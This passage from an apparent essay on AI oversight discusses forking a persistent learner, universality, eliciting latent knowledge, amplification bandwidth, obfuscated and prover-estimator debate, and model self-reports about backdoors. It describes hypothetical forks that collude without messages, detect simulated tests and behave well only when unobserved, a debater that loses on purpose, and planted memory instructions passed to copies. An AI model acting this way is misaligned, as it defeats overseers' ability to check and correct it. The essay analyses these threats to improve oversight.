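The case for trusting workers in the original scheme was that each did a short piece of work that a person could imitate and inspect. Forking keeps the pieces short but removes most of this reassurance. Ten minutes of a fork's work draws on years of learning, so a model would need much of the same knowledge to imitate it well. An inspector could read every step and still not know whether the fork rejected a proposal because of a sound feel for the council or because of something it wanted for itself.

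HCH also consists of copies, so copying alone doesn't cause this problem. HCH's copies are of Hugh, and people who trust Hugh have some reason to trust what he would say after a few minutes' thought. Byrnes's learner gets its motives from a reward signal and a lifetime of experience, and its overseers may not know what those motives are. Every fork has the same motives, so having a thousand forks vote can remove random mistakes but not the effect of those motives.

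Copies also inherit anything harmful in the learner's memory. *When Child Inherits* (2026) points out that if an attacker plants an instruction in an agent's memory, every worker that inherits the full memory also gets the instruction. The Claude Code handbook recommends using a fork to continue a line of reasoning but advises against using one to check it. Hanson expects copies of the same person to favour one another so strongly that ems would need strict policies against nepotism.

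The best answer is probably to limit what each fork can do. An overseer could give it one task and one hour, cut it off from other forks, and delete it afterwards. The fork couldn't pursue a project over many days or carry what it learned about its overseers into another task. The overseer could also test a saved learner more thoroughly than any employer can test a human expert. Because the saved learner doesn't change between runs, the overseer could start it from the same state a thousand times and see how often it cheats. Hanson's ems agree to enter simulations that they can't tell from reality, and he thinks suspecting they are in one makes them especially loyal.

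These are real advantages, but the tests are hardest to build for the learner that most needs them. A convincing simulation of the planner's city would have to represent the council, the engineers and the soil accurately, and she knows all of these better than the people building it. Her forks might notice that a simulated councillor was behaving oddly, realise they were being tested, and behave well only until they were working in the real city.

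A time limit also does little to stop a plan the learner made before it was copied. If the learner wanted a certain contractor to win, the fork writing the specification could include a clause favouring that firm, and the fork reviewing it could let the clause through. The forks wouldn't need to exchange messages, since each could predict what the other would do. Both pieces of work might look harmless to an inspector.

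Overseers could restrict the output further. Hanson describes a "safe" that holds two spurs and lets out only one bit. One em puts in a spur that knows a secret, and another em puts in a spur to hear it. The second em learns only whether her spur was persuaded, and she can rely on the answer because the spur is a copy of herself. A human overseer has no such copy, and even a copy might need years of study to follow the planner's reasons, because it would know only what the overseer knows. If the safe held only the planner's own forks, the one-bit limit would restrict what they could say but wouldn't give anyone a reason to believe it.

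The overseer could also go back to a version of the learner saved before it had much experience or had developed worrying habits. That version might be easier to trust, but it would lack whatever the learner had found out since, which is the problem forking was supposed to solve.

Limits on forks are therefore useful, but they don't replace the original argument for trusting the workers, because they reduce the harm a fork can do in an hour without showing that it is trying to help. If another method had already made the learner trustworthy, forking would be an excellent way to get more work out of it, but the safety would come from that method. Otherwise, the overseer has to judge the forks' reports while knowing much less than the forks do.

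## Whether an overseer's question tree can check a learner that knows more

People often check work that they couldn't have done themselves. A city council with no training in transport can still reject the planner's tram proposal if it finds that she added up the costs wrongly. Checking is harder when a mistake or a trick depends on something that only she knows. If she recommends electric buses and keeps quiet about the weak depot floor, the council has to use its question tree to uncover either this problem or some other reason to doubt her.

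### Knowing whatever the learner knows

In *Towards formalizing universality*, Christiano tried to define how much an overseer has to know. He called an overseer universal if it is better informed than any computation slightly less powerful than itself. For the council's tree, the relevant computation is the planner, or an artificial learner doing her job.

The definition compares the overseer's beliefs with the learner's. Anyone can find out what the overseer believes by asking it. The learner might not answer, or might lie, so Christiano lets an observer infer its beliefs from its behaviour in any reasonable way. For example, an observer who assumes that a chess program plays to win can infer from its moves which positions it considers good.

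Let E₁ stand for the overseer's estimates, E₂ for the learner's, and E for those of an outside judge. The overseer "dominates" the learner if, for every bounded quantity X and every simple enough fact Φ about the two sets of estimates,

E[X | Φ(E₁, E₂)] = E[E₁[X] | Φ(E₁, E₂)]

The tree passes the test only if the judge still trusts the overseer's estimates after hearing the learner's. Suppose the tree's estimate for converting the depot is 40 million, but the planner's own budgeting implies that she expects 60 million. If a judge who hears both figures moves towards the planner's, the judge must think the planner knows something missing from the tree, and the tree fails.

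Christiano gives the example of a learner that designs a computer with a hidden backdoor. If the overseer is universal and the backdoor would work, the overseer knows about it. The learner could still succeed by luck if an assumption that looks silly to the overseer turns out to be true, but nobody would have a reason to expect that.

The council needs only the part of this that bears on whether the planner's proposal is good, since most of her beliefs have nothing to do with buses. But it may be hard to say in advance which of her beliefs are relevant, as Fodor's argument about belief suggests.

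Christiano also asked which learners would be hardest to match, and imagined one that searches for a method that predicts past data well, then applies that method to new cases. If the method reasons from rules, such as "Bob's eyes are more likely to twitch when he is lying", workers in a tree can follow the same deductions, see that the rules fit the data and adopt them. If the learner designed a new method by reasoning, workers who understand that reasoning can see why the learner trusts the method.

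He was much more worried about opaque methods that "just work". Workers can learn fairly easily that such a method makes good predictions, but they have a harder time recovering the other beliefs inside it, interpreting them and deciding which to trust. The planner's feel for the council is such a method. Workers in the tree can count how often she has predicted a vote correctly, but they can't learn from that count that she suspects one councillor of taking a contractor's money.

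### Knowledge that trainers have no way to check

Christiano calls knowledge of this kind inaccessible information. Information is accessible if trainers can check it themselves, or if a model that has learned to report things they can check also reports it correctly. For example, trainers can check a model's prediction of what Alice will say next. To predict her words well, the model may need a detailed representation of her thoughts, but nothing in its training makes it report those thoughts.

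In *Reply to Paul Christiano on Inaccessible Information*, Alex Flint imagines a world that has machine learning but not Newtonian mechanics. Its scientists train a model on a few hundred days of observations of the planets, and the model predicts their positions accurately many days ahead. The scientists could use those forecasts for years without learning anything about gravity.

Training the model to explain itself doesn't obviously help, because trainers can reward only the answers that look right to them. The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* (ELK is short for eliciting latent knowledge) compares two models this training might produce. A "direct translator" reports what the underlying system believes has happened, while a "human simulator" reports what a person would conclude from the same observations. Suppose a camera shows a diamond on a pedestal, but the image may be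 false and the diamond gone. The human simulator answers that the diamond is there either way. The direct translator answers correctly either way, but a trainer who relies on the camera will penalize it for reporting that the diamond is gone.

One proposed remedy is to reward models whose answers vary more, since the direct translator gives different answers in some situations where the human simulator gives the same one. A model could presumably also earn this reward by varying its answers at random, so trainers would have to combine the reward with other checks.

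The trainers' difficulty also applies to a question tree, which can use only the knowledge its workers draw out. Christiano expected amplification eventually to run into knowledge that it never produces, so he doubted that amplification or debate would be enough on its own, though he knew of no better approach. He compared relying on checkable facts to running a company entirely on quick tests of measurable results. Such a company would use up whatever it didn't measure, including its customers' goodwill and the quality of its code.

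### Short messages or the whole file

How much a question tree can draw out depends partly on how much each worker may read. William Saunders distinguished two versions of amplification in *Understanding Iterated Distillation and Amplification*. A high-bandwidth overseer has between 15 minutes and a day and can read as much of the material as time allows. A low-bandwidth overseer sees only messages from a small, fixed set and passes everything else to other copies unread.

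A low-bandwidth overseer sees only very small messages. Christiano guessed that 10⁸ possible inputs would probably be safe and that 10³⁰ probably would not. With a vocabulary of 10,000 words, 10⁸ inputs are enough for every two-word phrase, and 10³⁰ are enough for every phrase of about seven words. In principle, someone could write down the overseer's response to every input in the smaller set and replace the overseer with that lookup table. So anyone who doubts that a tree of lookup tables could do a job should also doubt that a low-bandwidth overseer could.

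The limit is this severe for security reasons. A misleading philosophical argument, a blackmail threat or some other input might turn a well-meaning worker against the task, and that worker could then pass it on to others. If one report in 10,000 had this effect, a tree of 10,000 workers who each read a different report would contain at least one corrupted worker about 63% of the time. When there are few possible messages, the designers can hope to test how people respond to all of them.

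Wei Dai, who had defended HCH against the comparison with companies, considered an overseer who translates between two languages better than any machine. She relies on a feel for the languages that nobody has reduced to rules, and she can't use it if she sees only two words at a time instead of whole sentences in context. The only way Dai knew for a tree of such overseers to translate well was for each to act as a "human neuron", carrying out one small step of a translation program without using anything she knew about what the words meant.

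Dai thought the same loss would make the overseer less helpful. Working out what someone wants requires a sense of people that she can't fully describe. With only fragments to read, she would take requests too literally and often miss a sentence's second meaning. Christiano regarded many such mistakes as incompetence, which is less dangerous than working against the user, and believed a tree could become competent enough to avoid the worst of them.

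He also accepted that a low-bandwidth overseer would lose some abilities, and proposed that the tree learn to use outside sources safely, including human translators. Dai replied that this brings back the original choice. If the tree gives the translators large pieces of text, they might be corrupted or pass on something harmful, and if it gives them small pieces, their skill is lost again. In *Towards formalizing universality*, Christiano acknowledges that an overseer restricted to small inputs loses the know-how that a person can use only on large ones, so it is no longer universal from the point of view of someone who has that know-how.

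Saunders concluded that a low-bandwidth system learns explicit reasoning that people have to work out first, so it doesn't really learn to reason from humans. High-bandwidth overseers keep their common sense and could begin work sooner, but they are open to manipulation. If the council's workers read the planner's full report, they can apply everything they know about people and money, but she decides what the report contains.

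Christiano had some evidence that short messages can be enough for a judge to settle a dispute. He played three rounds of a game in which two people who could see a picture argued about what it showed, before a judge who couldn't see it. One player might say that it was a cat because it had pointy ears, and then support the claim about the ears by describing two lines that met at an angle of 60 degrees. If the players still disagreed at the end, the judge could look at one pixel. Christiano found that the honest player could win quite easily, and the judge didn't need to be able to recognise cats because the honest player could.

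### A flaw that neither side can find

AI debate, which Geoffrey Irving and colleagues proposed in 2018, gives the overseer such an ally. Two AI systems argue for opposite answers and break their claims into smaller ones until they reach a disagreement that a human judge can settle. In one example, a programmer AI submits a large code change, and a reviewer AI claims that a function returns the wrong value. Their dispute narrows to a single step, then to a library that the step uses, and finally to which version of the library is installed. The judge can look that up without understanding the rest of the code.

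Irving's group proved that a judge with little time could reach the right answer to very large problems in this way if both debaters had unlimited computing power. Real debaters have limited computing power, and in 2020 Barnes and Christiano described the problems this causes in *Debate update*. They had people debate physics problems in front of judges who knew less physics. The dishonest debater could often build an argument with a fatal error that neither debater could locate.

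Barnes and Christiano illustrate this with RSA-2048, a 617-digit number that nobody has been able to factor. The honest debater can run a quick test showing that it has factors. The dishonest debater picks a number X in the middle of the plausible range for a prime factor and argues that there is no prime factor below X and none above it. The honest debater knows that one of these claims is false, but would have to find a factor to say which. Barnes and Christiano don't think this trick would fool a judge, because an argument that relies on a problem this hard looks suspicious.

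Their general recipe is more worrying. To defend a false claim F, a debater can proceed as follows:

1. Choose a related statement A that has about a 50% chance of being true, and claim both "A" and "if A, then F". Exactly one of these is false.
2. Choose further statements B and C with the same uncertainty. Defend the first claim with "if B, then A" and "if 'if B, then A', then A". Split the second claim the same way, using C.
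3. There are now four claims, only one of them false, and each is equally likely to be the false one.
4. Continue splitting. After ten levels there are 1,024 claims and still only one is false.

A judge who checks one of these claims at random will find the error about once in a thousand debates. Unless the honest debater can say where the error is, the judge sees a long argument in which every step examined seems sound.

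An honest argument can look much like a flawed one. In the physics debates, honest arguments that were less than half complete had around 30 claims, and a judge often had to be at least 99% confident in each step to favour the honest side. If 30 steps each have an independent 1% chance of being wrong, the chance that all of them are right is about 74%. A dishonest debater can therefore say that a sound argument must contain a mistake somewhere, which is hard to refute without checking every step.

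An experienced debater may find an argument suspicious because she has solved hundreds of physics problems and this approach feels as if it will get messy, but she can't prove that to a judge. Barnes and Christiano think experts can justifiably be 90% confident of many more things than they could demonstrate to a layperson in steps the layperson can verify. In the discussion of their post, someone replied that debate probably doesn't work very well for knowledge gained by finding patterns in data.

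In amplification, the equivalent of an obfuscated argument is a question tree that includes subquestions the model doesn't know how to answer. A person looking at part of such a tree can't always tell it from a good one without unpacking the whole tree. In Ought's film-review experiment, the second expert could see the gaps that the judges missed, but in an obfuscated argument neither side can see them.

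The debaters could avoid the problem by writing out a complete argument in steps a person can judge, but *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* points out that such an argument may be far too long for an AI to produce, even when the AI's own reasoning is short. The planner might see in a moment that a tram route will fail, but a full justification would have to cover the clay, the junctions, the council and every concept that connects them.

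### Betting on the weak points

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) changed the rules so that the honest side doesn't have to find the flaw. One debater, Alice, makes the argument, and the other, Bob, only estimates probabilities.

1. Alice answers the question, and Bob states a probability that the answer is yes.
2. Alice says whether Bob's figure is too high, too low or about right. She also splits the question into a few subclaims that would settle it.
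3. Bob assigns probabilities to the subclaims, which imply a new probability for the original question. Alice gains if it differs from his first figure in the direction she named, and loses if it differs in the other direction. The larger the difference, the more she gains or loses.
4. Alice chooses one subclaim, and they repeat steps 2 and 3 with it. The stakes rise in every round.
5. At the lowest level, a person judges the remaining claim, and Alice gains or loses according to how far Bob's figure was from the person's verdict.

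Suppose Alice has made an obfuscated argument with four subclaims, one of them false, and neither debater knows which. Bob gives each a 75% chance of being true. If Alice picks one and says his estimate is too low, she has a 75% chance of being right and gaining 0.25, and a 25% chance of being wrong and losing 0.75. Her average gain is 0.75 × 0.25 − 0.25 × 0.75 = 0. In an ordinary debate Bob would have had to identify the false claim, but here he only needs calibrated probabilities.

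Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that, whatever strategy Alice uses, Bob can use computing power comparable to hers to find probabilities that she can hardly distinguish from the truth. An honest Alice can still win, because if Bob misjudges a true answer, at some point his estimates must become accurate or the human judge will contradict them. Because the stakes rise, she gains more at that point than she lost earlier.

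For Alice to win with an honest argument, the argument has to meet two conditions. The first is stability. If each subclaim in a step has at most a probability ε of being wrong, the conclusion of that step must have at most a probability ρε of being wrong:

P(wrong conclusion) ≤ ρ × ε

A low ρ means that small doubts about the evidence cause only small doubts about the conclusion. For example, if two thirds of the studies of a drug find that it works, the claim "most studies find that it works" has ρ = 4. If each study has at most a 1% chance of being wrong, the claim has at most a 4% chance of being wrong, even if the errors are correlated. By contrast, a bus plan that fails if any one of its twelve assumptions fails has ρ = 12.

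The second condition, which Brown-Cohen and colleagues call provability, is that Alice can correctly answer every subclaim that comes up. Knowing that the overall answer is right isn't enough.

If no stable argument exists, the protocol doesn't reward the liar, but it also rejects an honest Alice. Brown-Cohen and colleagues say that the protocol errs on the side of safety. This is true when Alice recommends something new, like a fleet of electric buses. But if she warns that a bridge will collapse and has no stable argument for it, rejecting the warning is unsafe.

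The guarantees are also quite demanding. For a debate with five levels below the top and ρ = 2, the theorem guarantees that Alice answers more than 95% of questions correctly at equilibrium only if each of the two conditions holds for about 99.98% of questions. The computing power in Bob's guarantee includes a factor of 2^(3q) for q subclaims in a step, which is 64 for two subclaims and about 69 billion for twelve. But the protocol saves work compared with checking the whole argument only when ρ is much smaller than q, so each step needs enough subclaims to support one another but not so many that Bob's task becomes enormous. These figures come from upper bounds in a proof, and a practical version might need much less.

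The main theorem in an earlier version of the paper was wrong because of how it defined stability, and the July 2026 version corrects it. The result remains theoretical and assumes that the human verdict at the lowest level is correct.

### What this means for judgement learned from experience

Judgement based on experience may be more stable than one might expect. The planner's feeling that the council will reject a proposal could rest on fifty small signs, such as who has stopped returning her calls. If most of them point the same way, she can be wrong about several and still be right about the vote. Such judgement resembles the drug studies more than a mathematical proof. Her knowledge of exceptions is less stable, because a single fact about a depot floor can reverse the verdict on a whole plan.

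Provability is the harder condition for her to meet. She may be unable to list the fifty signs, or may misjudge them when asked about each one separately, much as the translator struggles with two words at a time. The argument also has to end in claims that a person without her experience can judge. "The chairman sounded cool towards the idea" is a poor final claim if only she knows how he usually sounds. For this part of what Collins called tacit knowledge, the protocol would probably reject good advice as well as bad.

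Bob also needs much of what Alice knows. In the proof, his strategy is constructed by repeatedly playing Alice against herself, and it can consult her strategy at every step of its computation. For a persistent learner, the natural choice for Bob is therefore a fork that shares Alice's recent experience. A copy from three years ago would be inadequate, because Alice could exploit everything she had learned since. The game gives Bob a reason to expose her, since he gains exactly what she loses. But if both forks care more about something outside the game, such as getting a favoured contractor's bid approved, Bob could lose on purpose. The theorem can't rule this out, because it assumes that training has made the debaters play for the reward.

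### A plan in unfamiliar words

An overseer may not even be able to understand the proposal. In *"Act-based approval-directed agents", for IDA skeptics*, Byrnes imagines an AI that is inventing futuristic nanotechnology and considers the plan "What if I try exploring metastable covalent plasma flux resonances?" Byrnes made up the phrase, and the overseer has no idea what it means.

The problem is especially serious for approval-directed agents, which are meant to choose actions their overseer would approve of. A person forms several plans a second on an ordinary day, so nobody could review all the plans of a working AI. The AI would need a learned imitation of the overseer inside its planning process. But the overseer can't make sense of the resonances, so an accurate imitation couldn't either. It could reject every plan the overseer wouldn't understand, which would prevent the AI from inventing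 much, or it could approve some of those plans even though the overseer couldn't tell what they would do.

A commenter replied that the AI wasn't born with the concept either. If the phrase is nonsense, the overseer should reject the plan. Otherwise, the AI formed the concept from others that are, with luck, closer to ones a person can understand. Trainers could therefore reward the AI for explanations that let a simulated overseer understand the idea well enough to rerun the experiments.

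This seems right for a concept the AI built up in stages, such as a new branch of mathematics. An overseer could use a question tree to ask what each term in the definition means, then what the terms in those definitions mean. The obstacle is then the amount of study required, which matters less if the overseer can spend months on a single important plan. Rerunning an experiment is also a better test than checking whether an explanation is convincing, because an experiment can fail.

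The reply is weaker for concepts learned directly from experience. The AI may have run a million simulations and learned to recognise a kind of structure that tends to hold together, as a person learns to recognise a face. It could name the pattern, but there might be no simpler concepts that the tree's questions could use to break it down. Rewarding explanations that the simulated overseer understands might then lead the AI to give a simple but false explanation, as the human simulator would.

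### Teaching by example and asking the model about itself

An overseer can sometimes learn such a pattern without any explanation. AlphaZero, DeepMind's chess program, learned chess entirely by playing against itself, so it never had to put an idea into words. In *Bridging the Human-AI Knowledge Gap*, Schut and colleagues (2025) searched AlphaZero's internal activity for concepts that were rare in human games and that another network could learn from examples. Four top grandmasters then tried to solve positions that illustrated these concepts, studied the moves AlphaZero would have chosen, and tried new positions of the same kind. All four did better on the new positions than on the first set.

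The experiment succeeded in passing on knowledge that its holder couldn't state, and nobody had to copy the holder. But only four people took part, and they had spent their lives acquiring the background that made the examples meaningful. A beginner might have learned nothing from them. The selection also removed any concept that the second network couldn't learn, so the result doesn't show how much of AlphaZero's knowledge people could learn this way. And an overseer who learns from the program's moves learns to judge as the program does, which helps only if the program's judgement is trustworthy. In chess, the results of games show fairly quickly whether it is.

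In *Tell me about yourself*, Betley and colleagues (2025) trained language models on examples of a behaviour, such as choosing risky gambles or writing insecure code, with no description of the behaviour. When they then asked the models about themselves, the models could often describe what they had learned. A model trained to write insecure code, for example, described its code as insecure.

Training can therefore give a model a habit it can report, even though no one has described the habit to it. This is encouraging for a question tree, which could put the same questions to a learner. But the models and the people asking already knew words like "risky" and "insecure". The salesperson's thousands of small habits have no such names, and a model with a reason to hide a habit might not answer truthfully.

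Betley and colleagues also tested models with backdoors, which made them behave differently when a trigger appeared in the prompt. The models could sometimes tell that they had a backdoor, but by default they couldn't name the trigger. An overseer who learned only that a model had a backdoor would know to be suspicious of it, but not which of its actions to stop.
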